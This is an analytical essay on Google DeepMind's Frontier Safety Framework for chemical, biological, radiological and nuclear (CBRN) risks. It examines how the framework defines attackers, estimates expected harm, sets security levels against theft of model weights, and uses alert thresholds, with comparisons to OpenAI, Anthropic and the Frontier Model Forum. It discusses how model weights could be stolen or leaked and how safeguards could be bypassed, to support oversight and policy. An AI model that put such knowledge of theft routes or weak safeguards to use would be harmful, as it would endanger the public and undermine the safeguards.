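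The gap matters even though, on Righetti's figures, trained people account for little of the increase in capable attempts from a model that coaches everybody. The imagined model helps only trained people. If it doubled the share of doctorate holders who could make a virus, as Righetti expects a coaching model to do, the number of capable attempts would rise by about half, because doctorate holders make about half of those attempts without AI. This calculation is crude, and some of these people have a laboratory, but the increase is too large to ignore.

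In practice, OpenAI might well rate the model High anyway. To judge how much a model would help novices, it mainly uses written tests of laboratory knowledge, on the theory that novices lack hands-on skill and troubleshooting ability. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote 156 questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and OpenAI set the passing score at 36.4%, the score of a strong expert. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct answers. Counting refusals as correct, it passed three of four such tests.

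These questions give the model an expert's description of the problem. A novice might not notice that the experiment had failed, let alone describe it properly, so a model useful only to virologists could still get a high score. OpenAI also tends to be cautious when it is unsure. It treated its earlier GPT-5 thinking model as High, though it admitted in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

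The definition of the actor would matter more later. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials could change its conclusion about Astra. If such a trial used novices, the imagined model would look almost harmless, and OpenAI could lower the model's rating and relax the safeguards while still following the wording of its threshold. Google could not rely on that result alone, because its threshold would still require it to consider the virologists.

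### The Forum's "non-expert uplift"

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief treats these differences as minor. It sets out the biological thresholds of six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and finds a "convergence" on "non-expert uplift". A model reaches this threshold when its help "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that "low-skill threat actors" would normally need to create a biological threat.

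The Forum lists resources among the things an attack requires and does not describe what the attacker has, so its description does not match Google's "low-resourced actor". A model could meet the Forum's description by reducing the resources a novice needs for an attack, but not by reducing those a virologist needs, because the person it helps must still be low-skill.

The Forum's grouping has some merit. An untrained person working alone usually has little money and no laboratory, so all six thresholds cover much the same person in the most obvious case. The brief also draws on discussions among member companies. If Google was content with the summary, that is some evidence that it used "low-resourced" to mean something like "amateur" at the time. The Forum also says that there is full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled actors, and that several companies have thresholds for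 highly skilled ones too.

Still, the Forum groups Google's threshold with the others too readily. It says that "all current thresholds" are about closing the gap in expertise between people with limited scientific training and specialists, but Google's text mentions no such gap. In the Forum's table, Google is the only company that describes the attacker by resources alone. The other five all mention skill or education, although Anthropic mentions resources as well. The table also includes Anthropic's older threshold, which describes a funded attacker, so the Forum treats attackers with and without money as slight variations on the same actor.

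The brief's discussion of skilled attackers is about novel or highly dangerous weapons, so it doesn't fill the gap. Its example is a trained biologist who creates a dangerous new pathogen with a model's help. The discussion leaves out a biologist who makes a known pathogen with poor equipment, although Microsoft's medium level in the appendix would cover that case.

The Forum's description has fit Google's threshold less well since the brief came out, because version 3 of Google's framework dropped the reference to scientific protocols and added actors with medium resources. A company could run a good trial with novices, find no uplift, and reasonably conclude that its model was below the threshold the Forum describes. To reach the same conclusion about Google's threshold, it would also have to test people who have expertise but lack resources.

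## How much help and how much harm the threshold requires

A model can help an attacker without reaching the threshold, because the help also has to lead to enough harm. Google rewrote the requirements for both help and harm in version 3 of the Framework.

To reach the threshold in version 2, a model had to "significantly assist" a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols, and the help had to produce a "substantial increase" in the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google DeepMind didn't put numbers on any of these terms. In a footnote, it gave one example of how such an event might happen, "the use of a self-replicating CBRN agent". Chemicals and radioactive materials don't reproduce, so the example must be a pathogen. Google DeepMind had just extended the threshold to all four kinds of weapon, but it was probably still thinking mainly of epidemics.

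Version 2 based the threshold on what an attacker could do, so a model could reach it by making one kind of attack much easier, even if almost nobody wanted to carry it out. Version 3 instead requires uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it now assesses this harm more directly, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation".

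### A baseline without generative AI

Since version 2, Google has counted only help beyond what a person could manage without generative AI. For Gemini 3 Pro, this mostly meant comparing the model with the web. Experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage. At each stage, they had a short summary of what the internet alone offered and tried to get something more useful from the model. Google DeepMind reported that the model's answers on nuclear threats were generally accurate and actionable but provided minimal uplift because they added little to what was already online.

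Excluding other AI models from the baseline matters more as more are released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, and that four companies in turn release models that raise the chance to 0.02%, 0.03%, 0.04% and 0.05%. Each model adds 0.01 percentage points. If each company compared its model with those already released, all four could say they had hardly changed the risk, although together they had made success five times as likely. Compared with a baseline without AI, the fourth model raises the chance by 0.04 points, even though earlier models already provided most of that increase.

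Google DeepMind considers rival models only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the fourth model in the example were Google's, and a rise of 0.04 points were enough to cross the threshold. Google would have to build safeguards and write a safety case. If the third model had weaker safeguards, Google could argue in the safety case that attackers already had that model, so releasing the fourth would add at most 0.01 points.

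There is good reason to allow this argument, because holding back a better-protected model may not make anyone safer if the same dangerous ability is already on the market with poor safeguards. But it also brings back the problem of the four companies, since each could point to its most careless competitor. Google also considers, among other things, how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, but it doesn't say how much weight each should get. Version 2 gave only the likelihood and consequences of misuse as examples of what a safety case should consider. Version 3 was the first to explicitly include rivals' models in decisions about deployment safeguards.

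### The reference scenarios

Google now assesses uplift in its "reference scenarios". Judging by the expert-led tests, a scenario specifies an attacker and divides the attack into stages. Google DeepMind drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement to identify scenarios for Gemini 3 Pro. It also estimated the harm in each scenario, partly to decide which to prioritise, but called these estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

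The stages matter because an attacker usually has to get through all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has four stages with success chances of 50%, 10%, 10% and 50%. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the four, or 0.25%. A model that raises one of the 10% stages to 40% makes the attack four times as likely to succeed, at 1%. A model that raises one of the 50% stages to 60% only brings the total to 0.3%. If one stage is nearly impossible, such as getting the material for a nuclear weapon, even excellent help with the other three adds almost nothing. This may be why Google's conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro refers to uplift in "key stages of reference scenarios".

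The scenarios can cover more kinds of help than version 2's "dual-use scientific protocols" did, because an attacker also has to plan the attack and obtain materials. They could also make the threshold narrower, since a route to severe harm that isn't on Google's list doesn't count until someone adds it. Google says it will keep looking for more scenarios. Neither the Framework nor the Gemini 3 Pro report sets out the scenarios in full, so outsiders can't check the list for gaps.

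### How to calculate the added expected harm

The Framework doesn't give a formula for added expected harm, but the usual definition of an expected value supplies one. For each group of actors, we multiply the number of attempts by the rise in the chance of success and by the harm that a successful attack does. Then we add up the groups:

Added expected harm = Σ (attempts × rise in chance of success × harm per success)

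The table works through an example. All the numbers are invented, and the harm is in deaths.

| Group | Attempts | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with the model | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resourced | 200 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1,000 | 200 × 0.0004 × 1,000 = 80 |
| Medium-resourced | 20 | 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 20 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 200 |

The total is 280 added expected deaths. In relative terms, the model helps the low-resourced group more, because it raises their chance of success fivefold but only doubles the medium-resourced group's. But most of the added harm comes from the medium-resourced group. Although it makes a tenth as many attempts, its chance of success rises by one percentage point, 25 times the low-resourced group's increase.

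Under the formula, time savings like those from Gemini 3 Pro would add harm only if they led more people to try, let the same people try more often, or helped them finish before they gave up or the police found them.

In this simple form, the formula assumes that the model changes neither the number of attempts nor the damage from each success, but it could change both. Righetti, for instance, assumes in his estimates that people without doctorates would try twice as often if they had help. If the 200 low-resourced attempts became 400, the expected deaths from that group would be 20 without AI and 200 with the model, so the model would add 180 deaths instead of 80. To allow for such changes, Google would have to subtract the expected harm without the model from the expected harm with it. It would also have to choose a time period, because a model that adds 280 deaths a year adds 560 over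 two years.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many people will try. Suppose Google DeepMind thinks that 20, 200 and 2,000 low-resourced attempts are equally likely. The middle figure gives 80 added deaths, but the average of the three is 740 attempts, which gives 296 deaths. A company that used its middle guess would therefore badly underestimate the expected harm. Google DeepMind says that it includes a safety margin for the limits of its threat modelling and tests, but doesn't say how large the margin is. It also says that if it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it applies safeguards accordingly.

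Version 2 did not require guessing how many people would try to cause harm. Its threshold, a "substantial increase in ability", was based on a model's usefulness toward a harmful outcome, and the Frontier Model Forum calls such thresholds "effective proxies of risk". This proxy was less closely tied to actual danger than expected harm is, but easier to measure.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether the model in the example had reached the threshold, because neither the Framework nor the Gemini 3 Pro report puts a number on "severe". It is also unclear whether "severe" applies to the total added harm, which is 280 deaths in the example, or to the harm from each attack, which is 1,000 deaths. The second reading would need a minimum rise in likelihood, because otherwise the slightest help with a severe attack would count.

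If the threshold depends on the total, Google also has to decide whether to add up the groups and scenarios or check each one separately. In the example, neither group would reach a limit of 250 deaths alone, but the two together would.

### A model that helps only the medium-resourced group

Now suppose the model doesn't help low-resourced attackers, perhaps because its advice assumes a decent private laboratory and several people to share the work. Their chance of success stays at 0.01%. The medium-resourced group's chance still rises from 1% to 2%, so the model adds 200 expected deaths.

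Under version 3, this model reaches the threshold if 200 expected deaths count as severe harm. Version 2 required the help to go to "a low-resourced actor", so Google could have left the model below the threshold however many deaths it added. Google might have counted it anyway, and someone could stretch "low-resourced" to cover a team with a modest budget, but the wording didn't require either.

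A model could also reach version 2's threshold but not version 3's. Suppose another model raises a low-resourced attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 1% for a type of attack that only two people are likely to attempt. A hundredfold rise looks like a substantial increase in ability, so the model would probably have reached version 2's threshold if it helped with protocols. But if each success kills 1,000 people, the model adds only about 20 expected deaths, and Google might reasonably put it below version 3's threshold.

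### Did version 3 raise the bar?

On wording alone, version 3's threshold looks easier to reach. Google added medium-resourced actors, stopped limiting the help to protocols, and removed the words "significantly" and "substantial". "Severe" harm may also cover more than mass casualty events, such as contamination that kills few people but makes part of a city unusable.

Google DeepMind's comments on its thresholds suggest that it raised them. It called its version 2 CCLs conservative, presumably meaning that it preferred to act too early rather than too late. Version 3 leaves out this remark, and Flynn and colleagues presented the new definitions as "sharpened". If the old thresholds were deliberately low and the new ones are only for the most critical threats, fewer models should reach the new ones.

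Google's results also suggest that the threshold became harder to reach. Before version 3, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold, and Google at first couldn't rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro came later but didn't reach the alert threshold under version 3, which Google called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The newer model did better than Deep Think on a DNA cloning benchmark, and Google found no significant change on a benchmark for troubleshooting virology experiments. A change in how Google judged models is therefore a more likely explanation than a drop in capability.

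This is stronger evidence about the alert threshold than about the CCL. Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL either, so no model is known to have been above the old CCL and below the new one. Still, version 3 probably made the threshold harder to reach in practice for models that mainly save time or explain published science, even though it made the threshold easier to reach for models that help better-funded attackers.

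Google was right to raise the threshold if version 2's threshold covered models that would hardly have made attacks more likely, since unnecessary safeguards get in the way of ordinary biologists. Google also said it would continue to apply safeguards before models reached a CCL, and it did so for Gemini 3 Pro. But version 3's misuse procedure didn't require this. A model below every CCL automatically counted as posing an acceptable level of severe risk, so raising the threshold would make safeguards optional for some models that would previously have needed them.

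The move to expected harm also gave Google more discretion. An outside laboratory could test whether a model makes volunteers much better at a scientific protocol, but no experiment can show how many people will attempt an attack next year. The GovAI team member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the Framework for relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". This problem is more serious for a threshold that depends on guesses about attackers' intentions.

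### The tracked capability level

In version 3.1, Google added a lower CBRN threshold, the tracked capability level (TCL). A model reaches it if the uplift it gives low to medium resourced actors in the reference scenarios creates a "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm". In an April 2026 update to the version 3 announcement, Flynn and colleagues said TCLs would help Google "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner".

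The TCL and the alert threshold are both below the CCL. Google uses the alert threshold to tell when a model may soon reach the CCL. The TCL covers a smaller harm that matters in its own right, and a model could stay at the TCL for years without coming close to the CCL.

A model at the TCL needs safeguards and a review before external release, much like one at the CCL. Version 3 required neither below the CCL. Google doesn't have to write a safety case for a model at the TCL, and it sets no alert threshold or recommended security level for that level. The GovAI reviewer calls the new level "good practice" and suggests that other companies consider something similar.

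The TCL makes it more important to know whether severity refers to the total harm or the harm from each attack. Suppose a type of attack kills 20 people instead of 1,000, and a model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 6%. Over 200 attempts, the expected increase is ten successful attacks and 200 deaths, the same number of deaths as the medium-resourced group added in the earlier example. If severity refers to the total, Google should treat the two cases alike. If it refers to each attack, and 20 deaths are significant but not severe, this model reaches only the TCL.

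The wording of the TCL favours the second reading, because it describes the harm that attacks could do. But on that reading, a model could make any number of small attacks possible without reaching the CCL, and that result is hard to defend. Google could avoid it by treating the combined harm of enough small attacks as severe, but the Framework doesn't say whether it does.

Google DeepMind assessed the two levels separately in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, so it presumably has some way of telling significant harm from severe harm. It could publish a rough death toll for each without giving an attacker any useful information.

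## Why the threshold asks for limited protection against theft of the model

Google DeepMind also uses its description of the attacker to decide how well to guard the weights of a model that reaches the CBRN threshold. It recommends fairly modest protection, because it thinks the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

The protection matters even for models that Google never releases, since those may have few safeguards for a thief to remove.

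### The argument in version 2

Google DeepMind gave its reasons in two sentences beside the threshold. With one implicit step filled in, the argument runs:

1. A model at this level could enable so much harm that theft or a leak of its weights could be highly damaging.
2. The people it would help most have few resources.
3. People with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal the weights.
4. So security at about level 2 of a five-level scale is enough.

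The scale comes from RAND. Google recommended level 2 for its cyber thresholds too, because it thought cyber defences might improve along with the models. That made the net harm from a theft too unclear to justify security that would slow innovation. Google did not make this argument for CBRN weapons, and in version 3 Google DeepMind said that defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, which would favour stronger security. Apart from some general caveats about all the thresholds, the only argument for level 2 is therefore the claim about who could steal the weights.

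Version 1 contained no such argument, because Google DeepMind had not yet matched security levels to capability thresholds. It listed five levels of its own, from 0 to 4, and put the first step above ordinary industry practice at roughly RAND's level 3. It is unclear whether version 2 asks for less protection than version 1, because version 1 did not say which level a biological threshold would need and relied on a 2023 working paper whose levels may not match those in RAND's final report.

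### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attempts to steal weights into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC. Each of the report's security levels is the protection that would probably stop attempts in the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop them |
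|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3 | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | 3 |
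| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | 4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | 5 |

The budgets cover one operation and exclude what the attackers already have. An OC3 group starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks, and OC4 and OC5 groups also have the help of a state. Insiders are an exception within OC3, since they have much less money and expertise than the outside groups but can already reach sensitive systems.

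Google follows RAND's goals for each level but not necessarily its lists of measures. "Level 2" in the Framework therefore means security good enough to stop most OC2 attackers.

OC3 attackers are much more capable than OC2 attackers. RAND asked experts how likely attackers were to succeed at various steps of a theft from an average technology company with basic security. The experts gave an OC2 attacker at most a 20% chance of making progress through bribery, and the most capable OC3 attackers a 60% to 80% chance. These are rough averages for a single step, and a company at level 2 would be a harder target, but they suggest that level 2 does not cover some very capable thieves. It also does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

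### Where someone seeking a weapon falls on the scale

RAND classes attackers by their ability to break into a company, so training in biology doesn't raise an attacker's class. An untrained person working alone is at OC1 at best, since even OC1 assumes some professional expertise in computer security. The same is true of a trained biologist with little money. A small team might have $1 million, the top of the range Righetti gives for such teams, but it would still lack the ten security professionals and their infrastructure. Google's third premise is therefore plausible for most of the people the threshold describes.

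Google DeepMind began to mention OC3 in version 3 because OC3 is the first class of attacker that level 2 isn't meant to stop. The company had just added medium-resourced actors to the threshold, so a sentence about low-resourced thieves no longer covered everyone the threshold applied to. It wrote that the low to medium resourced actors likely to gain the most were unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft "at the level of RAND OC3 groups". If they did pose such a threat, level 3 would be needed by the company's own reasoning.

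At least two kinds of attacker don't fit this reasoning well. One is a Google engineer on an ordinary salary who wants to cause harm. He could count as "low-resourced" on the narrow reading, which leaves out skill, but RAND would put him in OC3 because of his access.

A rich group with few scientists also has a lot to gain from a model. Aum Shinrikyo spent an estimated sixty times the budget of an OC3 operation on weapons of mass destruction, and a similar group today could try to hire hackers. It could still steal the model even if Google considered it too rich to count as low or medium resourced, and therefore outside the threshold's definition.

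### A thief can pass the weights on

A bigger gap in the argument is that it works only if the person who steals the weights also uses them to build a weapon. A criminal gang with no interest in weapons could steal the weights and sell them, or publish them after Google refused to pay a ransom. An angry employee could post them online. People who could never have broken into Google would then have a model whose safeguards they could remove. Google's first premise covers leaks as well as theft, but its third is only about whether the people who would benefit could carry out the theft themselves.

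RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. It also judged that misusing stolen weights would be easy. The user would need the model's architecture, which might be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). That estimate is for 2024 models. An amateur would probably have to rent the hardware, but that is much easier than breaking into Google.

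Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 OC3 groups try to steal a model in a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and that a quarter of successful thieves would leak the weights. Each group then has a 1.25% chance of causing a leak. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak from these groups is 1 − (1 − 0.0125)²⁰, or about 22%, even if security measures stop every low-resourced thief.

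Google could justify level 2 by showing that capable thieves are very unlikely to leak what they steal, but the Framework doesn't discuss the question. A defender of Google's argument could reasonably argue that the chance is far below a quarter. A company that stole the weights to copy the technology would want to keep them to itself, and so would most governments. Criminals might sell to one rich buyer and never let an amateur near the model. The chance would still have to be very low, because a single public leak is enough to supply everyone and can't be undone.

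### What stronger security would cost and achieve

Google has two more general reasons for not asking for stronger security. The first is that security hinders research. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it wanted to balance reducing risks with "fostering access and innovation".

The burden of level 3 security looks bearable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale from weights to the research ideas behind AI models. They expect the restrictions to become noticeable at level 3 and to fundamentally change how a company works only at levels 4 and 5. Level 3 for weights alone would probably be less disruptive, because ideas exist in documents, conversations and people's heads and are therefore harder to contain. Google already recommends level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research.

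Google DeepMind's second reason is that one company can achieve little alone. If three companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can target the least protected one. Once that model leaks, good security at the other two no longer stops people from getting the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind calls this a "collective-action problem". In version 2 of the Framework, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 omits that warning, but Google DeepMind still says its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

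The collective action problem is a good reason to want a common standard, but not to set it low. It explains why a company might fail to meet a high standard alone. Google presents its levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, so it should choose a level that would be adequate if everyone complied. The argument is also weaker when Google's model is the most capable, because a thief then can't get the same ability by stealing a competitor's model.

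### Security level 2+

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommendation from level 2 to "Security level 2+", a level of its own that isn't on RAND's scale. It starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google's examples include:

- a dedicated team for insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
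- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- tests in which specialists imitate well-resourced attackers
- a round-the-clock search for intruders

Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups are almost exactly the attackers in RAND's OC3 category, and they matter most to the leak objection. The GovAI team member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the change as especially valuable now that more people recognise insiders as a serious risk for AI companies.

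Level 2+ offers less protection than level 3, which Google DeepMind says may add measures that "prevent unilateral access", harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Unilateral access means one employee can reach the weights without anyone else's approval. Background checks make Google less likely to give such access to a dishonest person, but they do little to stop an honest employee who later turns against the company. Requiring a second person's approval would make theft harder for both. Google says its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, so it may already require this for some models, but level 2+ does not clearly call for it.

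Google added "unauthorized modification" of the weights to the dangers in its written rationale, but otherwise kept the argument it had used to support plain level 2 seven months earlier. That argument can't explain the "+". It holds that level 2's failure to stop OC3 thieves doesn't matter, because the people who would gain most from the model aren't OC3 thieves. If so, extra protection against OC3 thieves is unnecessary. The argument might explain why Google didn't go all the way to level 3, but it still assumes that the thief and the user are the same person.

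Google also moved its cyber and manipulation thresholds to level 2+ at the same time, and barely changed their rationales either. It therefore probably decided to strengthen security generally, rather than changing its mind about who might steal a model for CBRN purposes. In the change log, Google gives the aim as protection against non-state actors and insiders, but doesn't explain why it now thought this necessary. Flynn and colleagues don't mention level 2+ in the April 2026 note they added to their announcement of version 3.

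In practice, level 2+ probably answers much of the leak objection, because it makes theft harder for the people most able to carry it out. But under version 3.1, Google can also accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for example because other companies apply the same level to similar models. If those companies protect their models badly, Google could do the same and still follow its Framework.

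### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic set a higher standard earlier, even though the users described in its threshold would be no better at stealing weights than the users in Google's. It based the standard on who might steal the weights, rather than on who would gain most from having them, as Google did. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, says ASL-2 protections defend against "opportunistic attempts to steal the weights", much like RAND's level 2. The higher ASL-3 protections must be suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". Anthropic required ASL-3 security for models at its threshold for known weapons, and it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it.

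Anthropic's standard also had a gap, because in the same month Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. But the controls it had planned for ASL-3 in 2024 included approval by more than one person and only temporary access to the weights, the kind of measures Google leaves to level 3.

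Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all Anthropic models, and security must now cover insiders too. Anthropic also recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4. Google introduced level 2+ two months later.

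## How alert thresholds give early warning

Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous abilities at intervals, and a model can improve between rounds. If the company reacted only when a test showed that a model had reached the CBRN threshold, the model might have reached it months earlier. The Framework therefore sets a lower alert threshold, which a model should reach first. Google checks for it with "early warning evaluations", which measure how close a model is to a CCL.

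### How far below the CCL an alert should be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company scores its models from 0 to 100 and that a model reaches the CCL at 80. If scores rise by 3 points a month and the company tests every four months, a model can gain 12 points between tests, so the alert threshold should be 68 or lower. With the threshold at 68, a model that scores 70 sets off an alert, because it would reach 82 by the next test. A model that scores 67 doesn't set one off, but it would only reach 79 by then, still just below the CCL.

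The 12-point safety buffer becomes too small if progress speeds up. At 5 points a month, the model that scored 67 would reach 87 before the next test without any warning. The company could lower the alert threshold to 60, or leave it at 68 and test about every ten weeks. Google DeepMind has listed both remedies since version 2.

Even a buffer that covers the whole gap between tests may leave little time to act. At the original rate, the model that scored 67 sets off its alert four months later, at 79, about ten days before it reaches the CCL. If safeguards take two months to build, the buffer has to cover six months of progress, so the alert threshold should be 62. If the test can also be wrong by 4 points either way, the threshold should be 58. When Google decides whether a model may have reached a CCL, it includes a similar safety margin for what it doesn't know about the model today. The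 buffer also has to allow for how much the model may change before the next test.

No version of the Framework gives a number for the CBRN alert threshold, and the threshold may not be numerical. In versions 1 and 2, the alert depended on results from the early warning evaluations. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind may also use expert assessments and other information. Expert concern can therefore trigger an alert even when the test scores don't, which is useful because a test may miss something. But outsiders can check a score more easily than an expert's judgement.

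### From a fixed schedule to a release schedule

The rules on testing, review and pauses all changed between versions.

| Version | When Google tests | Releases that need an accepted safety case | Pause wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Not settled for each threshold | "would put on hold" further work, or add protocols |
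| 2 | "regularly" | General availability | A response plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3 | Before a new model's first external release, and after material gains in ability | External releases | None in the rules on response plans |
| 3.1 | As in version 3, but only for gains that could undermine the earlier risk judgement, and with an exemption for low-risk releases | External releases | None in the rules on response plans |

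Version 1 had a "pass" condition rather than an "alert threshold", so a model that passed was cause for concern. Only Version 1 gives the size of the buffer. Google DeepMind planned to choose tests that it was confident a model would pass before the model came within one testing interval of the CCL.

That interval was a sixfold rise in "effective compute", which combines a model's size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. Google estimated that a sixfold rise roughly corresponds to a model two to two and a half times as large. The interval passes sooner when progress is faster. If a company's effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold rise would take about nine months; at fiftyfold growth, it would take about five and a half. The separate three-month interval was for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, presumably because fine-tuning can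 add abilities without adding much compute.

Version 2 dropped both intervals. Google said it would regularly test its most powerful models, along with any that might be far more capable than earlier ones. The alert was still meant to flag that a model might reach a CCL before the next tests. But without an interval, nobody outside the company could work out how large the buffer needed to be.

Under version 3, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external release, then assesses later versions of the model if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. Version 3.1 adds that Google must also believe the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google therefore doesn't have to repeat the CBRN tests just because a model has become better at translation, for example. But it has to decide whether the full tests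 are necessary before it has their results, so it relies on less intensive checks, such as general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of the early warning evaluations.

In these lighter checks, Google compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, rather than with the one just before, which helps it notice small gains that add up. If a company makes four updates in a row that each add 3 points to the score in the earlier example, none may look important compared with the version before it. But by the fourth update, the model is 12 points above the last fully tested version, which is the whole buffer.

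Timing assessments around releases makes sense for misuse, since outsiders normally can't use a model until Google releases it. It works less well for theft, because a thief could take a model that Google has been using internally for months. Version 3.1 says that risk management happens "as appropriate" throughout development, but the only fixed point for a full assessment is before the first external release.

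The release schedule also changes what an alert is for. If Google fully tests every new model before release, it can find out directly whether that model has reached the CCL, without an alert. The alert is then mainly useful for later updates and for the model's successors. Google DeepMind's glossary in version 3.1 is consistent with this, describing response plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL".

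In the same glossary, Google says it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs. This is a strange way to prepare for future models, because a new generation may improve by much more than a small margin. In the invented example, an alert threshold at 78 would be marginally below the CCL, but it would be reliable only if the company tested about every three weeks. Google also says the threshold should account for the possibility that a model will reach the CCL before the next assessment. If the two descriptions conflict, the second should take priority, because a buffer smaller than the likely improvement between tests can't reliably give warning before a model reaches the CCL.

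### What an alert triggers

Under version 3.1, three things happen when a model reaches an alert threshold:

1. Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and analyses the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed".
2. It uses the results to write a response plan.
3. It carries out the plan, which in most cases means applying safeguards of the kind a CCL would require. If the risks are acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

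An alert doesn't by itself require a safety case or delay a release. If the closer assessment shows that the model is below both the CCL and the TCL, Google treats its risk as acceptable, and any extra safeguards are a precaution.

Fewer people may now have to approve the response plan. In version 2, Google DeepMind said that corporate governance bodies would review and approve it, and named three internal councils as examples, including its AGI Safety Council. Versions 3 and 3.1 require a governance body to review safety cases but don't mention approval of response plans, though Google may still require it internally. In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI team member criticizes the new governance section for leaving out "who can block a deployment" and what happens when internal teams disagree.

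An alert also doesn't require Google to tell anyone outside the company. In version 1, Google was exploring whether to inform "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached an alert threshold. Since version 2, it has said only that it aims to inform governments if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A government might therefore not be told until a model had already reached a CCL.

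### What only a CCL triggers

Only a CCL requires a safety case that a governance body accepts before external release. Staff making that case can consider how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how hard those refusals are to bypass, and whether the model's abilities might improve after the assessment. If later monitoring leads to a material change in the safety case, the new version goes back for review.

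In version 1, Google DeepMind had a more measurable test for the second of its three levels of added safeguards. It would set a limit on the number of incidents in advance, then release the model only after a red team (specialists who imitate attackers) had shown that the safeguards met that limit. Google based version 2's procedure on that level but left out the limit. Since then, the procedure has depended on what the governance body considers adequate or acceptable.

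Version 3.1 improves one of version 3's examples of good evidence. In version 3, the example was test results implying that safeguards had made the risk "substantially lower" than it would be without them. In version 3.1, the results should imply that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards at all. This is a better standard because a company can halve a very large risk and still have a large one.

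Version 3 also requires this review for more releases than version 2, which covered only general availability. For example, if Google wanted to give a model at the CCL to a hundred companies for a private trial, version 3 would require a review because the companies are outside Google.

Under version 3.1, the trial would still need a review, but Google could skip testing the model first if it counted the trial as low-risk. The governance body would have to accept the risk even assuming the model was at the CCL. That reasoning is sound for a handful of trusted testers who could do little harm with any model, since test results wouldn't change the decision. It is less convincing for a hundred companies with many employees each. Google DeepMind describes low-risk releases as small and private, but doesn't say how small. If it skips the tests, there are no test results to trigger an alert.

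### The pause that disappeared

In version 1, Google DeepMind said that if a model passed the early warning tests before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. This wasn't quite a promise to pause, because Google could choose the protocols instead. Either way, it aimed to ensure that no model would reach a CCL without suitable security, or be on the market at a CCL without suitable safeguards.

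Pausing training is a good way to handle the ten-day warning. A company that stops training when an alert goes off can take two months to build its safeguards, however close the model is to the CCL. Without a pause, it needs a larger buffer or safeguards that are ready in advance.

Version 2 weakened the commitment. It said that if the available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve" pausing deployment or further development until better ones could be applied. Version 3 left this sentence out, and version 3.1 didn't restore it. Google gave no reason in either version.

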